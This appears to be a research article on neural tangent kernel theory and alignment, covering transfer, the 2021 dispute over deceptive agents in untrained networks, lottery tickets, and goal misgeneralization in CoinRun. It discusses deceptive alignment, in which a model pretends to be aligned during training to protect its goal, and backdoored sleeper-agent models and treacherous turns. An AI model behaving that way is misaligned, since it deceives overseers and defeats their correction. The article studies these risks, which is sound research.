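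The example with two points supports Wentworth's objection, since the old function changed the prediction at the test point in both cases. Interstice accepted the objection and narrowed the claim to say that the kernel limit does the minimal amount of transfer possible. Any learning method can benefit from earlier training if the second task is nearly the same as the first. In the kernel limit, a shared feature such as eyes helps only if its presence pushes the output in the same direction in both tasks. If the second task reverses the labels, the earlier training does harm. For two tasks that share features but are not simple multiples of each other, interstice expected the effect to be about zero on average.

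Wentworth also doubted that the kernel limit lacks features. Researchers often find features of trained networks in combinations of many units, and a combination can change noticeably even if each unit barely moves. Interstice agreed that some combinations do, such as the network's output, which changes as much as the task requires. Wentworth expected principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which activations vary most, to pick out exactly the combinations that training had changed.

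In the kernel limit, principal component analysis reveals little of what word embeddings have learned. It depends only on the inner products between embeddings, and the random part of these inner products is far larger than the learned part. Yang and Hu applied it to the embeddings of large American cities and states. In the kernel limit, the points were scattered essentially at random. With feature learning, cities and states formed separate groups, and the separation was clearer in wider networks.

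Wentworth's remaining argument was that kernels seemed to perform about as well as networks on the tasks people had tried. If kernels still can't transfer, then transfer in real networks must work for entirely different reasons than good performance on the original task, which Wentworth found hard to believe. Interstice replied that those tasks had been easy. The later work on photographs supports this reply, because a kernel can happen to suit the first task without giving the network anything reusable for a second.

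Wentworth had also found a small study in which transfer with the NTK appeared to work, but interstice noticed that its networks had gone through ordinary training before the kernel was computed. Such a kernel already contains the learned features, which is also why the problem described here doesn't apply to kernel theories of fine-tuning in real language models.

### What an aim learned later can refer to

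Suppose pretraining teaches a network to detect coins in pictures, whatever they look like, and a second stage then rewards it for moving toward gold coins. If the network learned features during pretraining, it has hidden units that respond to both gold and silver coins. The second stage may connect these units to movement, and the network will then move toward silver coins too, even though it was never rewarded for doing so.

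In the kernel limit, the outputs that control movement learn as if the first stage had never happened. Whether the network approaches a silver coin depends on how similar the two pictures were in the random network. It may still report every silver coin correctly, but this does not affect where it moves. The network therefore cannot learn in one task to pursue a concept it learned in another. With enough rewarded examples, it could still acquire the behavioral goal of collecting all coins in the second stage, but it would need as many examples as a network that had never seen a coin. The exception would be a concept that the random network already contained, a possibility alignment researchers debated separately in 2021.

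Language models are a harder case because they usually keep their output layer. Pretraining teaches them to predict the next word, and later training adjusts the same predictions. In the kernel limit, such a model would start later training with all the predictions it learned in pretraining. Predicting text well requires learning a great deal, so a model with "minimal transfer" could still be very capable.

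But the model would generalize what it learned in the second stage only according to the original similarities between inputs. If its developers trained it to refuse requests for help with burglary, it would respond much as before to a request for help with fraud that shared few words with the training examples. It might do so even if it correctly described both burglary and fraud as crimes when asked. The developers could train it to refuse many particular requests, but they could not make its refusals depend on the concept of a crime that it had learned in pretraining.

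A model that reads its own output could in principle get around this. If it first writes that the request describes a crime, that sentence becomes part of its next input, which makes the requests about burglary and fraud more similar. The concept would then pass from one task to the other through the written text, which developers can read, without any change to the hidden units.

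## The 2021 dispute over deceptive agents in untrained networks

If training in the kernel limit adds no features, whatever a trained network can do must in some sense have been available before training. In 2021, researchers on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site, debated whether this means that an untrained network already contains deceptive agents. John Wentworth supplied the premise from kernel theory, and two other alignment researchers, Abram Demski and Daniel Kokotajlo, drew the worrying conclusion that it does contain them.

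### Lottery tickets and the tangent space

The debate grew out of an experiment on pruning, which means deleting weights from a network. Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin of MIT trained a network, deleted the weights that had ended up smallest, reset the rest to their values from before training, and trained this smaller network. They often repeated this cycle several times. *Exploring the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, a survey for alignment researchers, reports the results for a small network that recognizes handwritten digits. A subnetwork with 21.1% of the weights reached a higher test accuracy than the full network in fewer steps, and one with 3.6% did about as well as the full network. Such subnetworks learned more slowly and generalized worse when Frankle and Carbin gave them new random weights instead.

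Frankle and Carbin concluded that a random network contains a subnetwork, the "winning ticket", whose starting weights happen to make it especially easy to train. This is the lottery ticket hypothesis. They went further and conjectured, without testing it directly, that ordinary training works by finding and training such a subnetwork, so large networks train well because they hold more tickets. The original hypothesis needed correcting, because MIT CSAIL, which hosts the project, reports that the subnetworks exist at initialization in small networks but only early in training in larger ones.

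Kokotajlo had described the idea more strongly, saying that a random network contains a subnetwork that is already decent at the task, and that training reinforces it and dampens the others. Wentworth, in *Updating the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, doubted that today's networks contain a dog-recognizing circuit before training, and suggested looking for the tickets in the tangent space. Each possible parameter change Δθ gives one function in this space, and these functions, rather than subnetworks, are the tickets. The random weights θ₀ fix the set of tickets, and training picks one that fits the data. Based on evidence from Mingard and colleagues, Wentworth thought that large networks barely leave the tangent space and that gradient descent in effect picks at random among the tickets that fit. Wentworth was "not confident enough to bet" on this against someone likely to understand the subject.

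In both versions, training is selection among models that exist at the start. Wentworth contrasted this with biological evolution, which took a long time to produce anything like an agent.

### The argument for deception at initialization

*Risks from Learned Optimization* defines a mesa-optimizer as a trained model that searches internally for outputs or plans that score well on an explicitly represented objective. This objective can differ from the loss function used to train the model. Evan Hubinger calls the problem of making the two match inner alignment in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP. The most feared mismatch is deceptive alignment. *Distillation of How Likely Is Deceptive Alignment* describes this as a case where a model has its own long-term goal, understands that it is in training, and pretends to be aligned so that training changes its goal less and people are more likely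 to deploy it.

Demski suggested in *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles* that some versions of the lottery ticket hypothesis imply that an untrained network already contains deceptive agents.

1. Developers train a network on data T, and it behaves well on T.
2. Someone could construct other data T′ that teach nearly the same behavior on T, plus harmful behavior on inputs that T does not contain. Attackers who plant backdoors in a model do this.
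3. If training only selects among tickets, the harmful ticket that T′ would select was in the network before training.
4. The harmful ticket fits T as well as the harmless ones do, so training on T gives no reason to reject it.

Demski was challenging a common kind of safety argument, which assumes that the untrained network is not deceptive and then tries to show that no step of training makes it deceptive. If the untrained network already contains deceptive agents, keeping training from introducing deception does not protect against them. Demski had first thought of this objection as a way to discredit the strong form of the hypothesis, because the conclusion seemed silly, but then became less sure that it was silly.

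On the tangent-space picture, training discards every ticket that scores less than perfectly and picks one of the rest at random. Kokotajlo expected deceptive agents to outnumber aligned ones among those remaining, so the result would probably be deceptive.

### Why an explicit objective would matter

Demski also thought that the usual definition of a mesa-optimizer was too narrow. He separated mesa-searchers, which search by comparing plans, from mesa-controllers, which steer toward an objective by any effective means. A thermostat, for example, keeps a room at a set temperature without comparing plans. Demski argued that a searcher and a controller are equally concerning if they are equally effective.

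Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, objected that this covers any highly competent system. Even a harmless robot vacuum cleaner steers the world toward clean floors. In narrowing the worry, Demski arrived at represented goals. Training on hard tasks with a limited number of parameters favors compact solutions. One compact way to act well in many situations is to represent the objective once and work out each action from it and a model of the world. A system built like this will push toward the same outcome from a wide range of starting points, including ones that did not occur in training. This consistency makes the system powerful, but also dangerous if the objective is wrong.

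The step from compactness to an explicit objective is the weakest in the argument. *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* argues that the programs gradient descent finds in realistic settings are much less likely to involve search than people commonly believe. A system can represent a goal without using search, so this objection applies more strongly to mesa-searchers than to Demski's broader category. A commenter on Demski's post raised a different problem, that a single value can be spread over many interlocking heuristics that together have the same effect. Such a system could steer consistently without any one variable encoding its aim. The maze network of Mini and colleagues had some of both, with an activation that redirected it and other cheese-seeking machinery that the researchers had not located.

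In the kernel limit, the pressure toward compact solutions has little effect. The trained function is a sum with one term per training example, and nothing forces the network to replace those terms with a single variable for the objective. This makes Demski's two arguments hard to reconcile, because the argument for deception at initialization assumes that training stays in the tangent space, while the argument for explicit objectives assumes that training builds compact structure inside the network.

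### What the tangent space contains

In one sense, the harmful ticket was in the network before training. A network in the kernel limit can fit any labels on a finite set of inputs, so its tangent space contains a function that gives a deceptive agent's answers to a million questions. It also contains functions that give the opposite answers or any random list of answers to those questions.

Finding a deceptive agent in the tangent space is not informative, because the space contains nearly everything and all the difficulty is in picking out the right computation. One participant remarked that a rock "contains" many deceptive agents in the same sense, because if we view the rock as a giant mixture of computations, we can surely find some that implement such an agent.

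A ticket is also only a description of what the linearized network would output if the parameters moved by Δθ. The untrained network doesn't run it as a computation, so until the parameters move, the ticket can't notice that it is in training or behave well to protect its goal, which is what deceptive alignment involves. If training selected a deceptive agent's ticket, the network would have that agent's behavioral goal, but training would not have given it a represented one.

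This answers the claim that the untrained network already contains an agent, but not the practical worry. A network that produced a deceptive agent's outputs would do the same damage as the agent, whatever its hidden units compute. The practical risk depends on whether training on T would ever select that ticket.

### Which ticket training selects

In the kernel limit, tickets that fit the data equally well do not have equal chances. The example with two training points, labeled +1 and −1, shows why. The kernel predictor gave 0.625 at a third input. Suppose this input occurs only after deployment and its kernel value with itself is 1. A harmful ticket fits both training points and outputs −1 at the third input.

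Both tickets lie in the tangent space and have zero training loss, but the ticket with 0.625 requires a parameter change of length 1.6, while the harmful one requires a change of length 3.2. If the network outputs zero at the start, gradient descent on the squared loss always arrives at the ticket with 0.625, because each step moves the parameters only along the gradients at the training inputs, which makes the total change the shortest one that fits the data.

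Here, Demski's T′ would be the same two examples plus the third input with the label −1. Training on T′ selects the harmful ticket, but training on T does not, so the existence of T′ shows only that the ticket is available.

Random starting outputs bring some chance back in. If the network initially outputs f₀, the prediction at the third input becomes

0.625 + f₀(x₃) − 0.77 f₀(x₁) − 0.15 f₀(x₂)

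An unlucky initialization could push this output to −1, though initialization is just as likely to push it the other way. A competently deceptive agent would need to produce the right harmful output on a great many inputs, not just on one by accident. If 100 unrelated inputs each had a one in twenty chance of producing the right output, the chance that all of them would do so is about 10⁻¹³⁰.

Kokotajlo's count of deceptive tickets therefore has to be weighted by how probable the random start and the kernel together make each one. Even a large number of deceptive tickets that fit the data wouldn't matter if their combined probability were close to zero. A commenter on Demski's post had made a similar suggestion, that benign tickets might outnumber the deceptive one. Demski accepted that this could rescue the safety argument if the mathematics worked out.

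Having a short description would not give a deceptive agent much weight in an untrained network, even though networks favor simple functions. Interstice, who argued with Wentworth about transfer, pointed out that the proofs behind the Bayesian picture show only that functions occupying a large share of parameter space are simple, not that every simple function occupies a large share. For example, the product of three bits out of 50 is about as simple as a rule can be, yet the kernel gives it an eigenvalue of order 1/50³.

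A network in the kernel limit can still behave badly. The value 0.625 follows from similarities in a random network, not from anyone's intentions. If those similarities are wrong for the task, the network may do harm on new inputs, but this is ordinary misgeneralization and requires no hidden agent.

### Masks and gradient descent

Wentworth had set subnetworks aside, but other participants pointed to pruning results that seemed to show complete solutions inside random networks. Zhou and colleagues (2019) deleted selected weights from a random network and left the others untrained. According to *Exploring the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, this alone gave up to 86% accuracy on handwritten digits and 41% on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%. When they optimized the choice of deletions, called a mask, the figures rose to 95.3% and 65.4%. *Uncovering a Winning Lottery Ticket with Continuously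 Relaxed Bernoulli Gates* (2026) describes a stronger later result, in which a random Wide ResNet-50, a large image-recognition network, contained an untrained subnetwork that matched a trained ResNet-34 on ImageNet photographs.

Proofs also show that a random network twice as deep as a target network, and wider by a factor that grows only with the logarithm of the target's size, contains a subnetwork that approximates the target. The target could be any network, including one that implements a deceptive agent.

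A mask can do so much because it involves many choices. Suppose the target needs a weight of 0.37, and the random network offers 20 parallel weights between −1 and 1. These have about a million subsets, one of which will usually sum to within 0.0001 of 0.37. Selecting that subset takes 20 yes-or-no decisions, and those decisions contain the information about the task. Zhou and colleagues themselves suggested that masking is a form of training. Wentworth gave the extreme example of a network with many connections between every two units, with strengths of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. Deleting connections can turn it into any circuit with the same number of units, but the original network doesn't seem to have had anything useful in it.

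Gradient descent is more restricted than masking. Before masking, the units of a potential dog detector also receive signals from the rest of the network, so none of them responds to dogs. Wentworth argued that gradient descent would not strengthen these units, because their activity is not correlated with dogs. Another participant thought that requiring a single unit to respond to dogs was too strict, since gradient descent can easily use a weighted combination of units. This objection is compatible with Wentworth's position, because such combinations belong to the tangent space, whereas an arbitrary mask can change the network far beyond it.

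Wentworth used a counting argument to suggest that a ready-made detector is unlikely. Ten on/off inputs already allow 2¹⁰²⁴, or about 10³⁰⁸, different rules, and no network has enough units for more than a vanishingly small fraction of them. Participants on both sides did find it plausible that a random network contains simple features such as edge detectors, and Jarrett and colleagues had shown in 2009 that random filters could work almost as well as learned ones in small image-recognition networks. However, a detector for "my developers are testing me" is much further from an edge detector than a dog detector is.

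The survey concludes that the evidence for the original hypothesis is strong but that the conjecture about what training does remains open. If Frankle and Carbin's procedure and the masking of untrained networks found almost the same subnetworks, that would be very strong evidence for the conjecture.

More recent papers have not settled the matter. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) accepts that winning tickets exist broadly, but notes little progress toward a practical way to find them before training. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) suggests that, where researchers have found tickets, training resembles identifying an existing subnetwork, though it presents this as an empirical regularity, not a theorem. *You Are What You Eat* (2025), a paper on alignment, takes the opposite view, that large models start out unorganized and gradually acquire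 structure. The difficulty of finding tickets before training fits this view somewhat better, but it is weak evidence because a ticket can be present and still be hard to find.

The ticket idea seems more natural for models that already have some training. *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis* (2026) reports that pretrained language models contain many sparse subnetworks that suffice for a later stage of reinforcement learning, and that a large enough random subset of the parameters reliably includes one. Pretraining has already given these networks useful features, so the result provides little evidence about randomly initialized networks.

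### When training leaves the tangent space

Wentworth's version also depends on real training staying close to the tangent space at initialization. One commenter proposed testing this directly by solving the linear equations for the best function in a random network's tangent space and checking whether it performs as well as a normally trained network. Chizat and colleagues' lazy VGG-11, which stayed near its tangent space, did much worse than the ordinary network, although slow learning caused part of the gap. A commenter on the survey doubted that the linear approximation applies to the latest language models, and another noted that it does substantially worse even for plain fully connected networks.

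Once features can change, the step from T′ to the untrained network fails for a simpler reason. Training on T′ may build the harmful behavior instead of finding it. A commenter on Demski's post compared this to brainwashing. If someone could brainwash you to turn violent at a certain code word and otherwise behave exactly as you do now, the "ticket" for this would in a sense already be inside you. But the ticket is just you, and the code word has no effect until someone does the brainwashing. Demski agreed that this reply fits the original lottery ticket hypothesis, in which the ticket still needs training, but thought it harder to reconcile with the tangent-space version, so this step of the argument depends on kernel theory.

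Without the kernel limit, then, it is again reasonable to assume that an untrained network is not deceptive. This does not support the other half of the safety argument, that training never makes the network deceptive. Rich training can build things that the random network did not contain in any usable form, such as the sum in modular addition, and it might also build a goal together with a model of the training process.

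Networks can learn deceptive behavior. In *Sleeper Agents*, researchers at Anthropic deliberately trained backdoors into language models and found that standard safety training could fail to remove them. In *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment*, Hilton (2024) explains that backdoors are a useful model of deceptive alignment because a deceptively aligned system would behave differently depending on whether it could tell that it was in training, much as a backdoored model behaves differently when its trigger is present.

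*Investigating the Treacherous Turn in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tried to produce agents that behave well until they have the chance to misbehave. This behavior did not emerge on its own in the general form the researchers wanted, but they could train it in with backdoor techniques. The result is mild evidence against the idea that deceptive tickets already exist in every network. It is weaker evidence about large models, because an agent in a toy environment may lack the ability to understand its own training.

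Forecasts of deception in capable systems vary widely. *Distillation of How Likely Is Deceptive Alignment* argues that deception is the likely outcome for a sufficiently intelligent model, because genuine alignment requires a very specific goal, which gradient descent must travel further to reach. Wheaton's *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default* puts the chance below one percent for transformative AI. Much of this disagreement is about what training builds and in what order. The theory of the kernel limit cannot help settle it, because in that limit training builds nothing inside the network.

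### Demski's later version

Demski returned to the argument in the discussion of *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, a post about improving alignment ideas by having one side propose them and another try to break them. In that version, a random network might contain the beginnings of a hypothesis that models the training process and aims for low loss, and training might then strengthen it. The argument therefore doesn't require the random network to contain a finished agent.

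A defender of shard theory, which holds that training gives an agent many motivations tied to particular contexts, called the argument bogus. The defender objected that it would apply equally to any loss function, even a perfect one, and that it singled out one kind of cognition from the very wide range that early training could strengthen. In the defender's view, the first gradients would build low-level features such as edge detectors, which would then influence later training. The agent might eventually model its training and perhaps deceive its developers, "but not right away".

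Demski did not think the argument was weaker for counting against every loss function, and expected that developers would need loss functions that depend on the network's internals as well as its outputs. Demski thought the disagreement depended on simplicity. If training favored simple hypotheses, and simplicity excluded those that model the training process, the problem would be close to solved, but Demski knew of no measure of simplicity that excludes them. The simplest program that fits a large amount of data from our universe may well model the universe, including the training process.

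Research on feature learning favors the defender of shard theory on the early stages. In the staircase task, gradient descent strengthened a feature only once it helped predict the label, and learning each feature helped the network learn the next. Similarly, a rudimentary model of the training process would have to lower the loss before training strengthened it. One commenter in the 2021 discussion made a related point about lying, that people learn it as a strategy only if they are already good enough at it to gain something.

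That consideration is weaker later in training. Knowledge of almost everything people write about helps a language model predict text, including knowledge of how developers train and test AI systems. A model can learn this in pretraining without any deceptive aim, and if it forms a goal afterward, it could use what it learned to pursue that goal.

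## Whether a kernel can predict which goal the CoinRun agent learns

An agent that collects a coin at the right-hand end of every training level could have learned either to reach the coin or to go right, since both goals fit the rewards. What the agent does when the coin moves depends on how its training generalizes, which kernel theory tries to predict. A kernel calculation can predict the learned goal in some cases, provided that someone can describe both goals as behavior on particular screens. The prediction can still be wrong, because a network in rich training may rely on a single cue where a kernel averages over several.

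### The coin and the end of the level

CoinRun is a simple platform video game. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced it to test whether agents can play levels they have never seen. The character starts at the far left, and the coin at the far right is the only source of reward. Touching any of the fixed or moving obstacles between them ends the level.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a network on 100,000 CoinRun levels for 200 million time steps, always with the coin at the right-hand end, next to a wall. Then they put the coin in random places the character could reach. The agent still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, but generally ignored the coin.

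An agent that runs right will often hit the coin by accident, so its success rate has to be compared with a baseline. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with 50,000 test levels. Their agent got the coin in 59.1% of them, while a policy that moved and jumped to the right at random got it in 55.5%. The difference could just reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters. In one level, it kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it. Langosco and colleagues instead compared their agent with a policy that couldn't see the coin, and their agent missed the coin somewhat less often. It may therefore have kept a weak tendency to go toward the coin.

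Going to the end wall is another proxy that fits the training levels, so the agent might have learned that instead of "go right." To check, Langosco and colleagues built levels in which the character can walk through this wall, and the agent kept going right in all 114 runs that reached it. The network also has a second output, the critic, which estimates future reward and guides training. The critic's estimates were highest just to the left of the wall, and they did not discernibly depend on whether a coin was visible. The critic and the part that chooses moves learned different proxies even though they share most of the network, which is evidence against a single represented goal that both use.

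Goal misgeneralization differs from a loss of skill, in which an agent does nothing sensible in a new situation. Langosco and colleagues made the difference precise by comparing how probable an agent's path is under two mixtures of policies, one whose policies each pursue some goal and one whose policies merely react to what is in front of them. An agent has misgeneralized its goal if it earns little reward but its path is more probable under the goal-directed mixture. In a small grid world, this test gave a probability above 99.9% that a path to the wrong square came from a goal-directed agent. The probability was about 7% for the path of an agent that wandered at random until it hit a memorized route. The test uses only the agent's movements, so it detects behavioral goals.

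### How a reward spreads from one screen to another

In reinforcement learning there are no correct labels, but a constant kernel still determines how each update generalizes. Suppose the agent can only go left or right. The network gives each screen s a score f(s), and the agent goes right with probability

p(s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−f(s)))

The simplest policy-gradient method, REINFORCE, makes the actions that led to reward more likely. After the agent has gone right on screen s′ and received a total reward G, the method moves the parameters along the gradient of log p(s′), multiplied by G and the learning rate η. The gradient of log p(s′) is (1 − p(s′)) times the gradient of the score, so by the definition of the kernel the score on any other screen changes by

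Δf(s) = η × G × (1 − p(s′)) × K(s, s′)

If the agent had gone left, −p(s′) would replace 1 − p(s′). Suppose η = 0.1, the reward is 10, and the agent is equally likely to go left or right on every screen. On a screen whose kernel value with the rewarded screen is 0.8, the score rises by 0.4 and the probability of going right rises from 50% to 60%. If the kernel value is 0.2, the score rises by 0.1 and the probability rises to 52%. So rewarding an action on one screen also makes it more likely on others, and its score there rises in proportion to the kernel value.

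Varga, Kulcsár and Haghir Chehreghani (2021), in *Constrained Policy Gradient Method for Safe and Fast Reinforcement Learning*, derive the general version for any number of actions. Their kernel compares the gradients of the action probabilities themselves, and they divide each return by the probability of the action taken. The formula also covers states the agent has never visited. They applied it to a wide network that learned to balance a pole and land a spacecraft in simulation. They trained the network slowly enough to stay in lazy training, so they could calculate which artificial rewards would make the agent take prescribed actions in chosen states.

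Over many updates, the score becomes its initial value plus a weighted sum of similarities to all the screens the agent has visited. The similarities are fixed, but we can't know the weights in advance because the agent's moves determine which screens it visits. In CoinRun, every visited screen comes from a level with the coin at the end, so what the agent does when the coin is behind it depends on how similar that screen is to screens where going right led to reward.

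Langosco and colleagues trained their agent with PPO, a policy-gradient method that limits how far each update can change the policy. With plain gradient descent and a constant kernel, using PPO would change the weights in the sum but not its form. But their optimizer rescales each parameter's steps, so the formula is only a guide to how their agent learns.

### A compromise and a commitment

A toy case shows what a constant kernel implies when two cues always agree in training. It is an illustration, not a model of the actual CoinRun network. Each screen carries a coin signal c, which is +1 if the coin lies to the right and −1 if it lies to the left, and a rightward signal r, which is +1 if the level continues to the right. The kernel gives them weights of 1 and 3:

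K = 1 × cc′ + 3 × rr′

During training both signals are +1, and the label is +1 for "go right". The kernel value of a training screen with itself is 1 + 3 = 4. On a test screen with the coin behind the character, c is −1 and r is still +1, so its kernel value to the training screen is −1 + 3 = 2. The prediction formula then gives

f = (3 − 1) / (3 + 1) = 0.5

On the test screen, the output still favors going right, but only half as strongly as in training. The weights 1 and 3 set this ratio before training began. Training with rewards gives the same ratio as training with labels, because each update raises the score on the test screen by half as much as on the training screen. If the training score is 4, the agent goes right 98% of the time in training and 88% of the time on the test screen.

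A network outside the kernel regime can treat the same signals very differently. Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, solved a two-layer "diagonal" network, in which each input has its own hidden units:

f = (u₁² − v₁²)x₁ + (u₂² − v₂²)x₂

Let the inputs be x₁ = c and x₂ = √3 r, and let all four weights start at the same value, whose square is q. The output then starts at zero, and the kernel starts at 8q(cc′ + 3rr′), which has the same 1 to 3 ratio as before.

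With squared loss, gradient descent in small steps changes each weight in proportion to the error, the input and the weight itself. A quantity that grows in proportion to itself grows exponentially. After training on screens where x₁ = 1 and x₂ = √3, the squared weights are therefore

u₁² = q e^S and u₂² = q e^(√3 S)

where S is the error accumulated over training, times a constant. The v's shrink by the same factors. Fitting the label requires

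q(e^S − e^(−S)) + √3 q(e^(√3 S) − e^(−√3 S)) = 1

If q is one millionth, the solution is S ≈ 7.66. The squared weight u₁² for the coin has then grown about 2,100-fold and u₂² for the rightward signal about 576,000-fold. Their growth differs this much because signal size appears in the exponent, and the rightward signal is 1.7 times as large as the coin signal. The coin contributes 0.002 to the output and the rightward signal 0.998. When the two conflict, the network outputs 0.998 − 0.002 = 0.996, so its output depends almost entirely on the rightward signal.

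Larger initial weights need less growth to fit the label, which brings the result back to the kernel's compromise:

| Initial squared weight q | Output when the cues conflict |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.01 | 0.81 |
| 0.0001 | 0.97 |
| 0.000001 | 0.996 |

The source of the factor of 3 also matters. Suppose both inputs have size 1, and the squared initial weights are q for the coin and 3q for the rightward signal. The initial kernel is the same as before, but now both signals grow by the same factor, so their contributions stay in the ratio 1 to 3 and the output is 0.5 however small q is. Two networks can start with the same kernel and the same output but end up with different preferences, so the initial kernel alone is not enough to predict which one will commit.

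The kernel at least gets the direction correct in these examples, but it can also get it wrong. Suppose the screen carries the same rightward signal and four coin signals of size 1, such as color, outline, shine and shadow. The kernel adds the coin signals and outputs (3 − 4)/7 = −0.14, which points toward the coin. The diagonal network with q at one millionth outputs 0.98, which points right, because the largest single signal outgrows each of the others.

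When Woodworth and colleagues trained ordinary image-recognition networks, the standard scale of initial weights was just outside the kernel regime, so a practical network might fall anywhere between compromise and commitment. The diagonal network is also simpler than a real one because it only reweights signals it is given, whereas the CoinRun agent has to extract any coin signal from pixels.

### How many levels must separate the two goals

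Varying the coin's position during training can determine which goal the agent learns. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent pursued it far more reliably, and more such levels helped further. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level later collected coins placed anywhere, so the training positions did not have to cover all the test positions.

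Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, tested smaller proportions in three grid worlds. In one, a mouse looks for cheese that is usually in a corner. Ordinary training produced a mouse that went to the corner unless at least about 10% of the levels had the cheese elsewhere. A world with keys and chests needed a similar proportion. In the third world, where the cheese usually lies on a dish, 1% was enough. The 2% in CoinRun is therefore not a general threshold.

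They also prove that training can produce the wrong goal even when it includes a few levels that distinguish the proxy from the intended goal. If returns range from 0 to 1 and only 2% of levels distinguish the goals, an agent that always pursues the proxy loses at most 0.02 on average. Training that stops within 0.02 of the best possible return can therefore end with the wrong goal. The theorem doesn't predict which goal the agent will learn, because that depends on the biases of the network and the training method, which they deliberately leave out.

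The toy kernel adds another reason, which depends on training time. Suppose the coin lies behind the character in a fraction of the training levels, where the correct label is −1. Only the coin signal then fits all the labels, so the kernel predictor will eventually follow the coin. With 2% of such levels, the two eigenvalues that set its learning speed are 3.94 and 0.06, so it unlearns going right about 66 times more slowly than it learned it. With 0.1%, the factor is about 1,300. If this is right, longer training should make rare exceptions more effective. Abdel Sadek and colleagues saw a slight effect of this kind in the world with the dish.

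They propose training on levels with high regret, meaning that the agent falls far short of the best possible return. If the mouse ignores the cheese, levels with the cheese away from the corner have high regret, so the method makes them more common in training. In the toy case, this would speed up the slow correction. They prove that an agent that comes close enough to minimizing its worst-case regret cannot misgeneralize badly on any mix of the available levels. Their best method worked at every nonzero proportion they tried, down to one level in 100,000, but it needed the exact best return for each level. When it used estimates from the agent's own past results instead, it did worse than ordinary training in the world with keys and chests.

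If no rewarded level separates getting the coin from going right, the information needed to tell these goals apart has to come from elsewhere. Armstrong and colleagues let their agent look at 50 new CoinRun levels without rewards. Their proprietary algorithm then produced two candidate reward functions, one for the coin and one for going right, and a person could choose between them by looking at two pictures. After further training on the chosen function, the agent got the coin in 71.7% of levels. An agent that pursued the average of both candidates, with no human choice, got it in 65.4%.

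### Predicting goals from a fitted similarity

The most thorough attempt so far to predict an agent's goals uses a formula that looks just like the kernel's. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 298 agents to reach objects of a given shape and color in small mazes, some on one goal and others on two in succession. They then offered each agent 276 pairs of objects, many of them new, and recorded which object it reached first. The choices were fairly consistent, and giving each object a single score per agent let them predict the more frequent choice in about 90% of held-out pairs.

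In the basic version of their model, training on a goal x gives any other object x′ the value

value of x′ = V × K(x′, x) / K(x, x)

where V is the value that the goal itself reaches. This is the kernel prediction formula for a single training example. The similarity K depends only on shapes and colors and stays fixed throughout training. A second stage adds only what the new goal still lacks. If the first stage has already given it 70% of its final value, training supplies the other 30%, and features that appear only in the second goal gain little. Brown and Young observed this inhibition in the agents, along with preferences from the first stage that persisted after the second.

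The model has 57 adjustable parameters for all 298 agents, while each agent's network has 4.8 million. Brown and Young fitted the model only to agents with one stage of training and could then predict the preferences of agents with two. This is good evidence that a fixed measure of similarity can predict behavioral goals without modeling hidden units.

Brown and Young's result is weaker evidence for the NTK, because they fitted the similarity to the agents' behavior instead of computing it from gradients. They also chose the relevant properties, shape and color, by hand. The similarity may not carry over to other objects either. In their mazes, shape usually mattered more than color. But when Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line and then made it choose between a red line and a yellow gem, it chose the gem, which matched the original line's color, 89% of the time.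 Both teams used convolutional networks, so a general rule that these networks prefer shape, or that they prefer color, would have failed in one of the two cases.

### Reading a prior over goals from the kernel

*Neural Tangent Kernel Distillation* took CoinRun as its motivating example and hoped to get the similarity from the network itself, before any training. In the prior that the kernel defines, the outputs at a list of inputs follow a bell-shaped distribution whose covariances are the kernel values, so a list of labels y has a probability density proportional to

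e^(−½ yᵀK⁻¹y)

Two goals can be compared by listing the labels each implies for the training and test inputs together, then computing which list is more probable under the prior. In the toy case, K has the rows (4, 2) and (2, 4) for the training and the test screen. The value of yᵀK⁻¹y is 1/3 for "go right", which implies the labels (1, 1), and 1 for "go to the coin", which implies (1, −1). The prior therefore favors going right by a factor of e^(1/3), or about 1.4. This mild preference is consistent with the compromise of 0.5 and very different from the diagonal network's commitment.

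The post ran this comparison on inputs from a one-dimensional interval, not on CoinRun, and even there the results were puzzling. After training a small network on five points, one of the writers calculated which outputs the prior made most probable at other inputs. At one input, the most probable output was around 3, but the trained network had no such spike. The writer suspected a mistake in the theory or the code but did not resolve the discrepancy.

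The post found no good way to express "is this network deceptive?" in sine waves, but the waves may be specific to its test. They are the kernel's eigenfunctions, the patterns it learns at different speeds. A commenter pointed out that the eigenfunctions are waves if shifting all the inputs leaves the kernel unchanged, regardless of the labels. Realistic data don't have this symmetry, so their eigenfunctions might be easier to interpret.

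Simple visual cues that usually predict the label get large eigenvalues in the neural tangent kernel. In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) used pictures in which an irrelevant cue usually predicts the label. In one set of handwritten digits, a small patch appeared in the corner of 95% of the low digits but only 5% of the high ones. The patterns with the largest eigenvalues relied on the patch, and in photographs of birds they relied on the background. For linear networks, Lim and colleagues proved that such cues get large eigenvalues because they define the largest clusters of training examples, and that they still dominate the output after training.

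*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) distinguishes how well a cue predicts the label from how easily a network learns to use it, and uses the NTK to explain the latter. Nonlinear networks were more biased toward easily learned cues than linear networks were, and depth increased the bias. In CoinRun, the two cues predict reward equally well during training, so only how easily the network learns to use each one can determine which one it follows.

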